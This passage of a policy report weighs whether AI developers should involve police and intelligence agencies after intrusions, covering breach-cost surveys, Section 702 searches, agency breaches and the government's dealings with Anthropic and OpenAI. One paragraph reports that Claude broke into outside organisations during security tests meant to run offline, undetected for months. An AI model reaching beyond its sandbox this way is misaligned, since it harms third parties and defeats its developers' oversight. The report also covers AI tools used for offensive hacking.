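In the 2023 survey, victims that called the police took an average of 273 days to identify and contain the breach, compared with 306 days for those that did not.

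These differences do not show that the police caused the savings, because each company chose whether to call. A company with good backups, a rehearsed plan and a lawyer is probably more likely to call, and would recover more cheaply even without police help. If companies instead call mainly when an attack is severe, the survey would understate the benefit. IBM doesn't publish enough detail to settle this. The apparent saving doubled within a year, which may reflect a change in which companies took part more than any improvement in policing.

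IBM acknowledges that the survey's sampling was not scientific, so margins of error cannot be applied to the results. It also believes that the sample leaned towards organisations with mature security programmes. IBM's commercial interest is probably less of a concern here than in its claim that AI security tools save $1.9 million per breach, because IBM does not sell police assistance.

Another result from 2024 suggests a smaller effect. According to SC Media, 63% of ransomware victims that involved the police did not pay, compared with 59% of all ransomware victims in the same survey. Since 52% of victims involved the police, these figures imply that about 55% of the rest did not pay either. The gap of about eight percentage points could easily come from differences between the two groups.

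In 2025 IBM repeated the previous year's figure for the saving from government help and wrote that organisations "didn't see—or realize—that benefit this year", because fewer had asked for help. It did not publish a new cost comparison, so it is unclear whether the saving had shrunk for those that did ask. The headline findings of IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* do not include a new comparison either.

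The survey is also a poor guide for a large AI developer. IBM excludes very small and very large breaches from its averages, and the largest breach in the 2025 study involved 113,620 records. A chatbot company could lose far more records than that in one intrusion. The survey counts costs such as notifying customers, fines and lost business, which would be a small part of the harm if a foreign government obtained a model's weights.

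Insurers' records might support a better comparison, because insurers know each victim's size, defences and claims. CISA's *Cybersecurity Insurance and Data Analysis Working Group Re-Envisioned* describes a plan to use insurance analysis to find out whether organisations that follow two other CISA programmes face less risk. A study like this could compare ransomware victims that called the police with otherwise similar victims that did not.

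### Why victims do not call

Axios reported that companies fear that the FBI will demand overly broad access to their networks, that they will be named in future lawsuits, or that the attackers will leak stolen data in retaliation. In a 2021 survey by Talion, which sells security services, about 45% of cyber professionals thought that calling in law enforcement would slow data recovery and distract their technical staff. The question measured expectations, not what happened to companies that called. Adam Flatley of the security firm Redacted told Axios that many companies wrongly expect investigators to take over, when the FBI typically just wants to identify the culprits and recover any money.

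Some victims don't report an attack because they are busy dealing with it. Austin Berglas, a former FBI agent, compared an attacked company to someone whose house is burning, for whom calling the police is "the last thing you're thinking about". This explains why companies don't report during a ransomware attack better than it explains why they don't report a quiet theft, after which they have weeks or months to consider it.

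Academic research has looked more closely at individuals than at companies. *Understanding Human and Interface Design Factors in Canadian Cybercrime Reporting* (2026) surveyed 411 Canadians and found that 31% had reported a cyber incident, often to a bank or service provider. The most common reasons for not reporting were that the incident did not seem serious enough (24%), that people did not know where to report it (22%) and that they thought reporting would not help (20%). These percentages do not apply to large companies, which have lawyers who know where to report. But the most common reason resembles OpenAI's explanation for not reporting its 2023 breach to the FBI, that a lone hacker posed no threat to national security.

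Agencies are also less useful when few victims report intrusions. Smith said the FBI sometimes has a decryption key but does not know who needs it. Each report gives investigators another chance to catch a criminal's mistake, such as briefly exposing his real internet address. A company that does not report an intrusion forgoes help and leaves the FBI with less information to help the next victim. Governments therefore have good reason to encourage reporting, although the company that reports may get none of this wider benefit.

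### Studies of information sharing

The 2015 information-sharing law was based on the belief that companies and agencies would defend themselves better if they exchanged more data. Sedenberg and Dempsey (2018), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures*, interviewed 16 practitioners and experts and concluded that the law had brought little improvement. Companies shared relatively little with the government, and what the government shared was often outdated or unusable. Interviewees complained that the technical requirements for joining the official exchange were hard to meet. Several described a reluctance to share anything with any US agency after Edward Snowden's disclosures, regardless of the formal rules.

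Sixteen interviews cannot establish whether sharing reduced the number of successful intrusions, and some of the interviewees' complaints may no longer apply. But the interviews and Michael Daniel's observation that sharing changed little when the law lapsed both suggest that legal protection was not the main obstacle to sharing.

Sedenberg and Dempsey thought the most effective exchanges might be informal ones between people who already knew each other, with each agency contributing what it does best. An intelligence agency would have most to offer against a foreign government, the FBI against criminals, and Homeland Security on repairs. They also described how trust can weaken as a group grows. The banks' information-sharing centre had 7,000 members by 2017, and eight of the largest American banks had formed their own smaller group within it. The handful of leading AI developers could probably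 form such a group quite easily because there are so few of them, although they compete more directly than banks, which need one another to complete trades.

### How exposed OpenAI and Anthropic are

In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three (SL-3) on RAND's five-step scale. Level three is roughly enough to keep out criminal syndicates but not leading state-backed groups. The rating came from two unnamed people. Reuters could not independently verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

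Anthropic had already acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced methods. It added that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level. The admission is stronger evidence than the anonymous rating because it went against the company's commercial interest. The statement about other developers also spread the blame across the industry.

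Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that more investment was needed and that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security requiring cooperation between government and industry. According to Protothema, OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic also said that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work, according to *חשש בארה"ב* on the Israeli news site ynet. The company could take these costly steps without any agency's help. None of the reporting contains evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

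Rosen argued that the companies need more from the government, including classified threat assessments and specialised security expertise. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA, put more of the responsibility on the developers, saying they could do "a lot more" and should be required to. Arnold (2025) argued in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that leading labs should be treated as strategic national assets. He thought Chinese intelligence services were very likely already targeting them, and that building secure data centres would take years while models were improving within months.

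The ratings show that the companies need better protection, but not that an agency could provide it. Much of what RAND recommended in 2024 is work for the developer, such as giving fewer people access to the model weights. RAND found that none of its priority measures was widely implemented, though all were feasible within a year. A company that has not finished this work would probably gain more from finishing it than from a classified briefing. Government help becomes harder to replace at the top two levels, where the attackers are state services that a company knows little about.

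### Help that money cannot buy

A developer can hire former agency staff, as OpenAI has done. These recruits bring skills and contacts, but someone who leaves the NSA no longer sees new intelligence.

An agency's most distinctive contribution is current, classified knowledge of foreign intelligence services. If the NSA has intercepted a foreign service's plans, it may know that a particular developer is a target before the operation reaches the developer's network. A private firm can study the malware after an attack, but it cannot lawfully intercept the communications of the people who ordered the attack.

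Agencies also have legal powers that companies lack, including arrest. A security practitioner told Sedenberg and Dempsey that nothing removes attackers from circulation "quite as well as putting them in jail for their crimes". Arrest works well against criminals and employees within reach of the police. A foreign intelligence officer working from his own country is unlikely to be arrested, so a developer facing one can expect less help from a criminal investigation.

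Governments can also act abroad. The FBI used agents stationed in 72 countries to distribute Hive's keys, and German and Dutch police helped to seize the gang's servers. Such cooperation is much harder to arrange when the attacker works for the government of the country where the servers are.

### Limits on what agencies know and can deliver

Sceptics reply that agencies often cannot provide these benefits when a company needs them. CISA has lost roughly a third of its staff. Much of what intelligence agencies know is classified, and companies can receive it only if they have cleared staff and approved networks and buildings. Sedenberg and Dempsey found that these restrictions kept some government information from being shared. One Homeland Security programme worked around this by giving classified indicators to a few large communications and security providers, which used them to protect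 their customers. The customers need no clearances, but they are protected only against the kinds of attack that those providers can block.

Private firms may also see more of the network than agencies do. Two Yale law students argued in Mint in October 2026 that the government often knows about an attack before the victim does, and cited CISA's 4,300 warnings. The warnings are weak support for that claim because they rely on tips from security researchers, infrastructure providers and threat-intelligence companies, according to CISA's *JCDC Cultivates Pre-Ransomware Notification Capability* (2023). CISA adds speed, reach and a trusted name, but someone else usually discovers the attack. A private body could in principle pass on the same tips, though it might struggle to persuade a stranger to act on them.

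Companies sometimes identify state-backed attackers themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic reported with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's AI tools to attack technology firms and government agencies. Anthropic did not reveal how it had detected the operation or linked it to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025), so an agency may have helped. But Anthropic had an advantage that no agency had, because the attackers were sending their instructions to its own model.

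In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude had broken into outside organisations during security tests that were supposed to run offline. Some of the intrusions dated from April. The company found them only because OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to audit 141,006 test runs, as Gallagher, Manson and Robertson reported. There is no public sign that any government agency had noticed them either. The episode is evidence against relying on a developer's own monitoring, but it does not show that government monitoring is better.

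### From ransomware to espionage

The evidence on ransomware suggests that agencies can prevent some losses when they have a decryption key or an early tip. How far this applies to espionage against an AI developer depends on the kind of help. Early warning is the most promising benefit, because a developer that learns of an intruder in time can cut off access before the intruder steals the model weights.

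CISA's record may not be a good guide to how quickly an agency would warn an AI developer about a foreign intelligence service. CISA's warnings are quick partly because they start with private tips that it is free to pass on. A warning about a foreign intelligence service might come from an intercepted message or a human source, and the agency would have to decide how much it could reveal without losing that source. It might wait, as the FBI reportedly did with the Kaseya key, or give a warning too vague to act on. It might also warn the developer at once, because the theft of a leading model would itself harm national security. No public record shows which of these agencies usually do. Delay matters more for a developer than for most ransomware victims, because neither a payment nor a later arrest can retrieve every copy of a model.

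## What oversight records show about victims' data

An intelligence agency can sometimes warn a company because it has found the company's name in communications it had already collected. The FBI describes searching for such names as a way to protect victims. Civil-liberties groups object that the same searches let the FBI read Americans' messages without a warrant. The best-documented searches use data from Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the US law that lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Judges, inspectors general and an oversight board have examined how agencies handle this data, and some of their findings concern victims.

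### How a victim query works

Collection under Section 702 starts with a foreign target, who may be a hacker working for a government. The agencies give American communications and cloud companies the target's email address or phone number, and the companies must hand over the target's messages. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. When an American writes to a target, the agencies collect that message too.

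A victim query is a search of this stored material for the name or accounts of a person or company that the FBI thinks hackers are targeting. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) sets out the procedure. The FBI may start with a tip from another agency or a foreign partner. An employee chooses search terms, such as the company's name or a staff member's email address, and must opt in to search Section 702 data, which the FBI's systems exclude by default. The employee writes a justification and gets approval from a supervisor or a lawyer. The search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. The search collects no new data, but the employee may read whatever it returns.

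If a foreign hacker emailed a colleague a list of passwords stolen from an AI developer, a search for the developer's name could find that email, and the FBI could warn the company. The same search might return an engineer's ordinary correspondence with a foreign researcher or official who happens to be a target. The developer would have supplied none of this material and would probably never learn of the search.

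Before warning a company, an agency may also have to request the company's name. Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person", a term that also covers some companies. Asking for the name is called unmasking. Agencies frequently do this to notify hackers' targets, and requests rose sharply in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

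The FBI can search only a small part of the collection. It receives data on targets relevant to its own full national security investigations, about 3% of all targets (roughly 10,600) in 2025. A developer's name could therefore be in the NSA's data even if an FBI search finds nothing.

### How many searches the FBI makes

The Record's *New data shows increase in FBI searches of Americans’ data last year* gives the following totals for FBI searches about Americans. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from a letter the FBI sent to Congress in March 2026. Each recent reporting year runs from December to November.

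| Reporting year | FBI searches about Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The government first reported nearly 3.4 million FBI searches of Section 702 data for 2021 and later revised that total downward. Reuters' *FBI searches of data collected without a warrant nearly triples last year* (2022) reported that about 1.9 million of the original total concerned potential victims of foreign hackers trying to get into critical infrastructure, such as power plants. According to CNN's report, carried by KTVZ, the FBI attributed the threat to Russia but did not say whether the hackers worked for the Russian government or a criminal group. A senior FBI official told reporters that the bureau had identified a pool of potential victims and "ran that against our 702 collection", according to The Record's *FBI searched foreign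 intel database 3.3 million times last year*.

The FBI may have looked up far fewer than 1.9 million American companies and people. One person can account for ten search terms, and the FBI often runs many terms together in what it calls a batch job. If a single term in a batch of fifty concerns an American, the FBI counts all fifty as searches about Americans. There is no public figure for how many American victims the FBI warned, so the largest known use of victim queries is not evidence of how well they work.

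In January 2025 the FBI began separately counting searches made mainly to protect the person or company concerned, which the official fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) calls "victim queries". It used 786 search terms for these that year, and 3,934 for "subject queries" about people or companies that were targets or subjects of its investigations. The victim-query figure leaves out cases in which the employee was unsure whether the purpose was protective. Even so, victim queries apparently fell from more than half of all searches in 2021 to about a tenth in 2025.

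ODNI attributes the low recent totals largely to stricter controls and to employees' caution about following new rules. It described the 2025 total as "slightly increased", although it rose 34%. Staff at the federal privacy board warned in April 2026 that failing to search for Americans where appropriate could mean missing threats. If victim queries prevented much harm in 2021, some companies should have missed useful warnings after a fall this large. No agency has published evidence of this, though a company that never received a warning would have nothing to report.

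### Searches that broke the rules

The FBI has improperly searched for the names of people who came to it as victims. In 2019, an FBI specialist ran about 124 searches on people who had applied to join a community programme, people who needed to enter a field office to carry out repairs, and people who had reported that they were victims of a crime. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises Section 702 in secret, described the searches in a November 2020 opinion that the government later released in part. They broke the rule that a search must be likely to find foreign intelligence. The published opinion does not suggest that the FBI used anything it found against these people, but the episode gives companies some reason to worry about being searched for after they report a crime.

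In another case, an FBI analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, citing a need to protect the campaign from a foreign government's attempts to influence it. Justice Department reviewers concluded that only eight of the search terms were connected closely enough to foreign influence to justify a search. An agency could make the same mistake with an AI developer's customer list, since a real threat to the company would not justify searching for everyone who uses its products.

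The largest group of known violations involved searches about civil unrest and was unrelated to protecting victims. The Brennan Center's *Civil Liberties Advocates’ Statement on PCLOB Section 702 Report* (2023) quotes the privacy board's finding that these improper searches "numbered in the tens of thousands" between November 2020 and December 2021. The FBI has acknowledged improperly searching for people involved in the Capitol riot of January 2021 and people arrested at racial justice protests in 2020.

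The record has improved since then, at least by the government's own measure. The March 2026 fact sheet reports 98.9% compliance for searches about Americans and says the Justice Department and the FBI's internal auditors review all of them. If that rate applies to every search in 2025, about 80 broke the rules. Most of these would probably have been careless mistakes, since any failure to follow the procedures counts as a violation.

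The reviewers all work for the executive branch, but they must report violations to the court and Congress. A handout by EPIC (2026), the group that sued the NSA over Google, points readers to a statement by Senator Ron Wyden about "major compliance problems" with Section 702. The court's latest approval of the programme, from March 2026, would be a better source than either Wyden or the fact sheet. In the spring, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to publish the approval within 15 days, but it was still secret in early December.

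### The privacy board's split over court approval

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a federal body whose members can read classified records. In a September 2023 report on Section 702, the board concluded that "the United States is safer with the Section 702 program than without it" (quoted in Reason's *Government Watchdog Calls Out Dangers in Section 702 Surveillance*, 2023). Three of the five members approved the report. The other two, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, voted against it because they thought it was too critical, and asked that nobody attribute it to them.

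The Board's members disagreed most sharply over whether a judge should approve searches about Americans. The majority wanted the surveillance court to approve the search terms before the government could see the results (Marquis, 2023, *PCLOB's Split on FISA Section 702, Explained*). The FBI could still run a search first to learn whether there were any results. Sharon Bradford Franklin, who chaired the Board, told The Record that requiring court approval was the only recommendation she knew of that the Biden administration opposed.

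Victim queries are a hard case for the majority's proposal because the government is trying to help the person whose information it searches for. Franklin replied, in a separate statement excerpted by the Brennan Center, that most of these "defensive" searches raise the same privacy risks as other searches about Americans. She argued that in the FBI's strongest examples, the government could probably show probable cause or rely on an exception for consent or an emergency. She also thought the government had struggled to give examples of the value of searches about Americans, although it could easily show the value of the whole programme.

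Williams and DiZinno argued that court approval would burden agency staff without evidence of much benefit to privacy, according to IAPP's *PCLOB report further divides FISA Section 702 reauthorization talks*. They added that it could make the FBI investigate Americans more intrusively, presumably because agents would need facts about a person to show a judge. This objection is serious when the person is a possible victim about whom the FBI knows almost nothing. Travis LeBlanc, a member who sided with Franklin, answered that court review would reduce errors.

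Whether a court could review these searches depends on how many there are. About 28% of the FBI's searches about Americans returned any data in 2025, so a judge would have had to consider roughly 2,100 searches, about 220 of them for victims, before any exceptions. The court could probably manage that with more staff. It could not have reviewed the 1.9 million terms of 2021 one by one, and the FBI could hardly have asked everyone they covered for consent. An exception for emergencies would have had to cover most of those searches.

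The dispute matters less when a company has already asked for help, because the company can agree to searches for its name and for particular accounts, and both sides of the Board would presumably accept that. It cannot so easily consent for the employees and customers whose accounts it lists. The majority's proposal to require court approval would also not protect foreign users of an American chatbot, since it covered only searches about Americans.

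The Board can no longer provide the independent check it offered in 2023. President Trump removed its Democratic members in 2025, leaving Williams as the only member, and the Board needs three for a quorum. The April 2026 report praising Section 702 came from the Board's staff, under a policy for operating without a quorum. Critics at the ACLU and the Center for Democracy & Technology told Nextgov that it should not count as a Board report.

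### The status of Section 702 in December 2026

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. The House had voted down an extension the day before, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court approvals and orders to companies stay valid until they expire. The court reportedly gave its last approval in March, for one year. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027 (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

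The search rules also remain, because the old law still governs approvals that are in effect. Congress tightened them in April 2024. The FBI may no longer search solely for evidence of a crime, except to meet its duty to disclose evidence in court cases or to respond to a threat of death or serious injury. A lawyer must approve every batch job, which would now include a search on the scale of 2021. The Justice Department must audit every search about an American within 180 days.

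In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the director of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters in both parties hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill before January, and that the incoming Democratic majority would probably want to reform it. More than 25 civil-society groups objected to adding it without a proper debate. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November. If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each new target after March, based on evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They could still get orders against known state hackers, but would probably watch fewer people and so have less data to search when a company needs help.

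An AI developer may also have to supply data under this law. Since 2024 the definition of a communications provider has covered almost any service with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, apart from places such as hotels and restaurants. A company that stores chatbot conversations would plausibly qualify. If so, the government could order it to hand over a foreign target's conversations, whether or not the company had sought or accepted an agency's help with an intrusion.

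### Collecting what hackers steal

An agency can also obtain a victim's data by monitoring the hacker who steals it. In June 2015 the *New York Times* and ProPublica used documents from Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor, to describe how the NSA did this. The agency searched the cables that carry international internet traffic for internet addresses that hackers used and for "cybersignatures", patterns that identify their malicious software. When a hacker sent stolen files across one of these cables, the NSA could copy the files along with the hacker's commands.

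In two secret memos in mid-2012, Justice Department lawyers allowed the NSA to search without individual warrants for addresses and patterns that it could tie to a foreign government. The agency had also sought permission to target hackers it could not tie to any government. ODNI's spokesman responded that nobody should be surprised that the government gathers intelligence on foreign powers that break into American networks.

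He had a point, since an agency can hardly study a foreign hacking operation without seeing what the hackers take. The problem for the victim is that the agency then holds a second copy of private data that its owner never agreed to share, and the agency's own rules determine how long it keeps the data and who may search it. If the hackers encrypt what they steal, the agency might be unable to read its copy. The documents, which are more than a decade old, show what the lawyers allowed. They do not show how much stolen data the NSA kept or that anyone misused it.

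The surveillance court has since approved collection about foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, from 2025, drug trafficking. ODNI lists no separate category for hacking. State hackers clearly fit under foreign governments, but a criminal gang with no state behind it is harder to include. The NSA is therefore most likely to be watching the traffic of state hackers, who are also the intruders an AI developer has most reason to fear. If state hackers stole conversations from a chatbot company, the NSA might obtain those conversations even if the company had told it nothing.

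### Audits of the 2015 information-sharing Act

Inspectors general have found much less to criticise in the sharing of indicators under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act requires the inspectors general of seven departments and offices to report on it jointly every two years. In their published reports through 2023, they identified no case in which shared indicators had led to a privacy violation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, concluded in 2018 that the agencies had met the Act's requirements for protecting personal information.

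These results are reassuring about how the agencies handled indicators, and they are evidence against the prediction that the Act would become a surveillance programme. But indicators seldom contain anything private, so the agencies had little to mishandle. The inspectors did not audit disk images or conversation logs that victims had given the FBI during an investigation, so the results provide little evidence about the data a chatbot company would worry about most.

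Use of the main exchange, CISA's automated system, had also collapsed. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported in 2024 that the system had its fewest participants since 2017, and that the volume of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The inspector general traced much of the fall to a single federal agency, which had stopped contributing because of security concerns about moving its data into the system, so the fall is weak evidence that companies had lost trust in the government. CISA also had no strategy for recruiting and keeping participants. Developers have less reason to join an exchange that contains so little, whatever they think of the privacy rules.

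### Breaches of the agencies' own networks

Agencies can follow every rule on searching and sharing data and still have it stolen. China allegedly took more than 20 million personnel files on government workers and their families from the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency. US officials believe Chinese intelligence has combined those files with data from banks and health insurers to track American spies, according to Newsmax's *US Officials Worry China Stealing AI Secrets for Spying* (2023), which summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report. These were personnel files, though, not data from companies that had asked the government for help.

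A breach at CISA in January 2024 is closer to a developer's situation. Hackers used a flaw in remote-access software to reach a system in which chemical plants had filed security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied the files but warned the companies that they might have been copied. The law had required the plants to file this information, whereas a developer can usually decide how much to give an agency.

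Hackers also target investigators' requests for data. In November 2024 the Associated Press reported that hackers linked to Beijing had broken into several American telecommunications companies and tried to copy information covered by court-ordered law enforcement requests. The FBI suggested they might have been trying to compromise surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The breach was at the companies, but it shows why a foreign service would want to see an investigation's files. An intruder who learned which of his accounts the FBI was asking about could abandon them before anyone traced him.

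The suspected Chinese breaches of sensitive FBI and CIA networks, which the *New York Times* reported on 4 December 2026, were part of a cluster of intrusions at several US agencies. The hackers used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer had released that summer to help organisations defend themselves. Artex floods a target with attempts to exploit known, unpatched flaws, according to Business Standard's *China-linked hackers likely used AI to breach sensitive FBI, CIA networks*. If the hackers got in that way, the agencies had left open the kind of weaknesses they routinely tell companies to fix.

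The extent of the breaches is unclear, and there are no reports that the hackers took any victim's files. According to The Straits Times, the Chinese embassy said China opposes hacking and accused others of spreading disinformation, while the FBI and CISA declined to comment. President Trump said of US and Chinese spying, "I think we spy better than they do." For developers, the report is mainly a reason to share less data with government agencies.

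### Searches that nobody outside can count

The published figure of 786 victim queries covers only the FBI. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used or approved 7,724 search terms about Americans in 2025, some to deal with hacking threats to infrastructure. The NSA made a further 8,328 searches of metadata, such as who contacted whom and when. ODNI does not publish how many of these searches were for victims. The yearly counts also leave out searches of communications that agencies collect abroad under presidential authority, outside Section 702.

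No public record mentions a search for an AI developer. The 786 terms may include several developers or none. Congress made the FBI notify members of Congress when it searches for their names, with some exceptions, but gave companies no similar right. If a developer asked the NSA whether it had been the subject of a search, the agency would probably refuse to confirm or deny it, as it did with EPIC.

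In 2023 OpenAI contacted the FBI about a former employee who it feared had taken secrets to China, the *Wall Street Journal* reported. An examination of the person's laptop had raised suspicions, but the person was later exonerated. A suspected link to China is a common reason to search foreign intelligence, so the FBI may well have searched Section 702 data for the former employee's name. Such a search would probably have been about a suspect, even though it began with a company asking for help. Neither OpenAI nor the former employee would have had any right to know about it.

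## Agencies that also buy from, test and restrict AI developers

The NSA may be best placed to recognise a foreign intelligence service inside an AI developer's network. In 2026 it also used developers' models, took part in testing them and, according to press reports, reviewed unreleased models. Other parts of the same government blacklisted one developer and forced it to withdraw two models for more than two weeks. A developer deciding whether to confide in an agency has to weigh these other dealings. Much of the newspaper reporting on them relies on anonymous sources.

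### The NSA as a customer

American intelligence agencies were using commercial AI well before 2026. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. Anthropic sells the agencies a version of its model called Claude Gov, which it adjusted to accept documents with classified markings that the public version of Claude might refuse to read. Agencies typically run these models on secure servers cut off from the public internet, so using Claude Gov does not let an agency see what the public types into Claude.

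In June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was using Mythos, an Anthropic model, for offensive cyber operations, and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency to adapt the model and guide its use. Anthropic tightly limits who may use Mythos because it is so good at finding flaws in software. One person close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, it is unclear whether the engineers help with live operations or whether any current operation uses the model. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

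If the report is right, the NSA would want to protect a tool that it uses itself, and it would already know people at Anthropic whom it could warn about an intrusion. But foreign intelligence services would have another reason to break in, and Anthropic might find it awkward to refuse a request for data from an agency that is a customer and hosts the company's staff.

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. In February the Pentagon threatened to cut the company off unless it dropped its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. They had been negotiating a $200 million contract, and the administration wanted access for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk, roughly the same category as the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. A federal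 judge in California temporarily blocked one version of the designation in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon's blacklist stand. By May the Pentagon had signed large AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

The ban did not cover what Anthropic supplied to the NSA, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. One part of the department was therefore treating the company as a danger to national security while another was reportedly relying on its best model. The NSA's goodwill did not stop its parent department from acting against Anthropic, so other developers may not be able to rely on a good relationship with the agency for protection. However, the dispute was over what a customer may do with a product, and nothing in the public record suggests that the Pentagon used information Anthropic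 had given the government in confidence.

### Tests on classified systems

Anthropic also worked with intelligence agencies to look for weaknesses in the government's own computers. The agencies ran the tests through Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that gives selected organisations access to Mythos so they can repair their software. A US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive and secure government systems within hours.

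Senator Mark Warner had described the same tests more dramatically, telling a Senate hearing on 11 June that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports the official's more cautious version, that the model found the flaws within hours but could not necessarily exploit them in that time. The official spoke anonymously and Warner was repeating what he had heard, so neither is a very good source for the details. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. It is fairly safe to conclude that the tests took place and worried people.

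In these tests, the agencies let an outsider's tool search their most sensitive systems for faults, which is the risk a developer takes when it calls for help. Each side therefore has some reason to be discreet about the other. The government still has more power, because it can restrict Anthropic's business and Anthropic has no comparable power over the government.

### The June order and the June directive

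On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on the security risks of the most advanced models. It sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government early access to a model, and it disclaims any intention to create mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The NSA's director decides, after consulting other security officials, which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then let the government examine those models for up to 30 days before they go to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The NSA also runs the classified benchmarks. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the scheme "voluntary in form" but noted how much machinery it creates.

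Ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as RecentlyHeard's *Anthropic Says Trump Admin Has Lifted Export Controls On Claude Fable 5* reports. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, presumably because it could not reliably check each customer's nationality. It said the government's security concern did not justify the suspension. If Anthropic had been dealing with an intruder in its network during those two weeks, the order would have barred some of its engineers from using the company's best tools to find the intruder.

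More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift the directive. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that taking good defensive tools away from Americans helped their adversaries. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported on 24 June that some of the NSA could no longer use the model, so the restrictions evidently did not suit everyone at the agency.

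The Commerce Department first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted that his department had worked closely with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). He used the word "approve" even though an order issued four weeks earlier had disclaimed any licensing regime.

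Lutnick also set out terms in a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and releases for future models, and "to inform the US government of any malicious activity", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that the department kept the right to require licences again if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

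The promise about malicious activity may change how Anthropic responds to intrusions. Telling an agency about an intrusion is usually voluntary, but Anthropic could now lose the right to sell its best models freely if it breaks the promise. The AZB understood the promise to cover activity involving the models, which would include customers who misuse them and probably thieves who copy them. It is unclear whether the promise also covers a stolen laptop or an intruder in the payroll system.

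### The review of unreleased models

OpenAI also accepted limits that month, delaying the general release of GPT-5.6 and offering the model only to vetted partners after discussions with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was needed but that he disliked the idea of the government choosing the customers.

These cases were public, but VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article of 6 December, that the NSA also scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He describes this as in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". He writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but he could not establish why it keeps this quiet.

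VandeHei doesn't name sources for these claims or say which models he means. Some or all of the "several" could be Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, in which case the hidden part of the regime would be smaller than the article suggests. His account is still plausible. Developers would take the government's requests seriously even without a licensing law, because it can impose export controls overnight and buys a great deal of software. So the text of the June order and VandeHei's description of what happens in practice could both be accurate.

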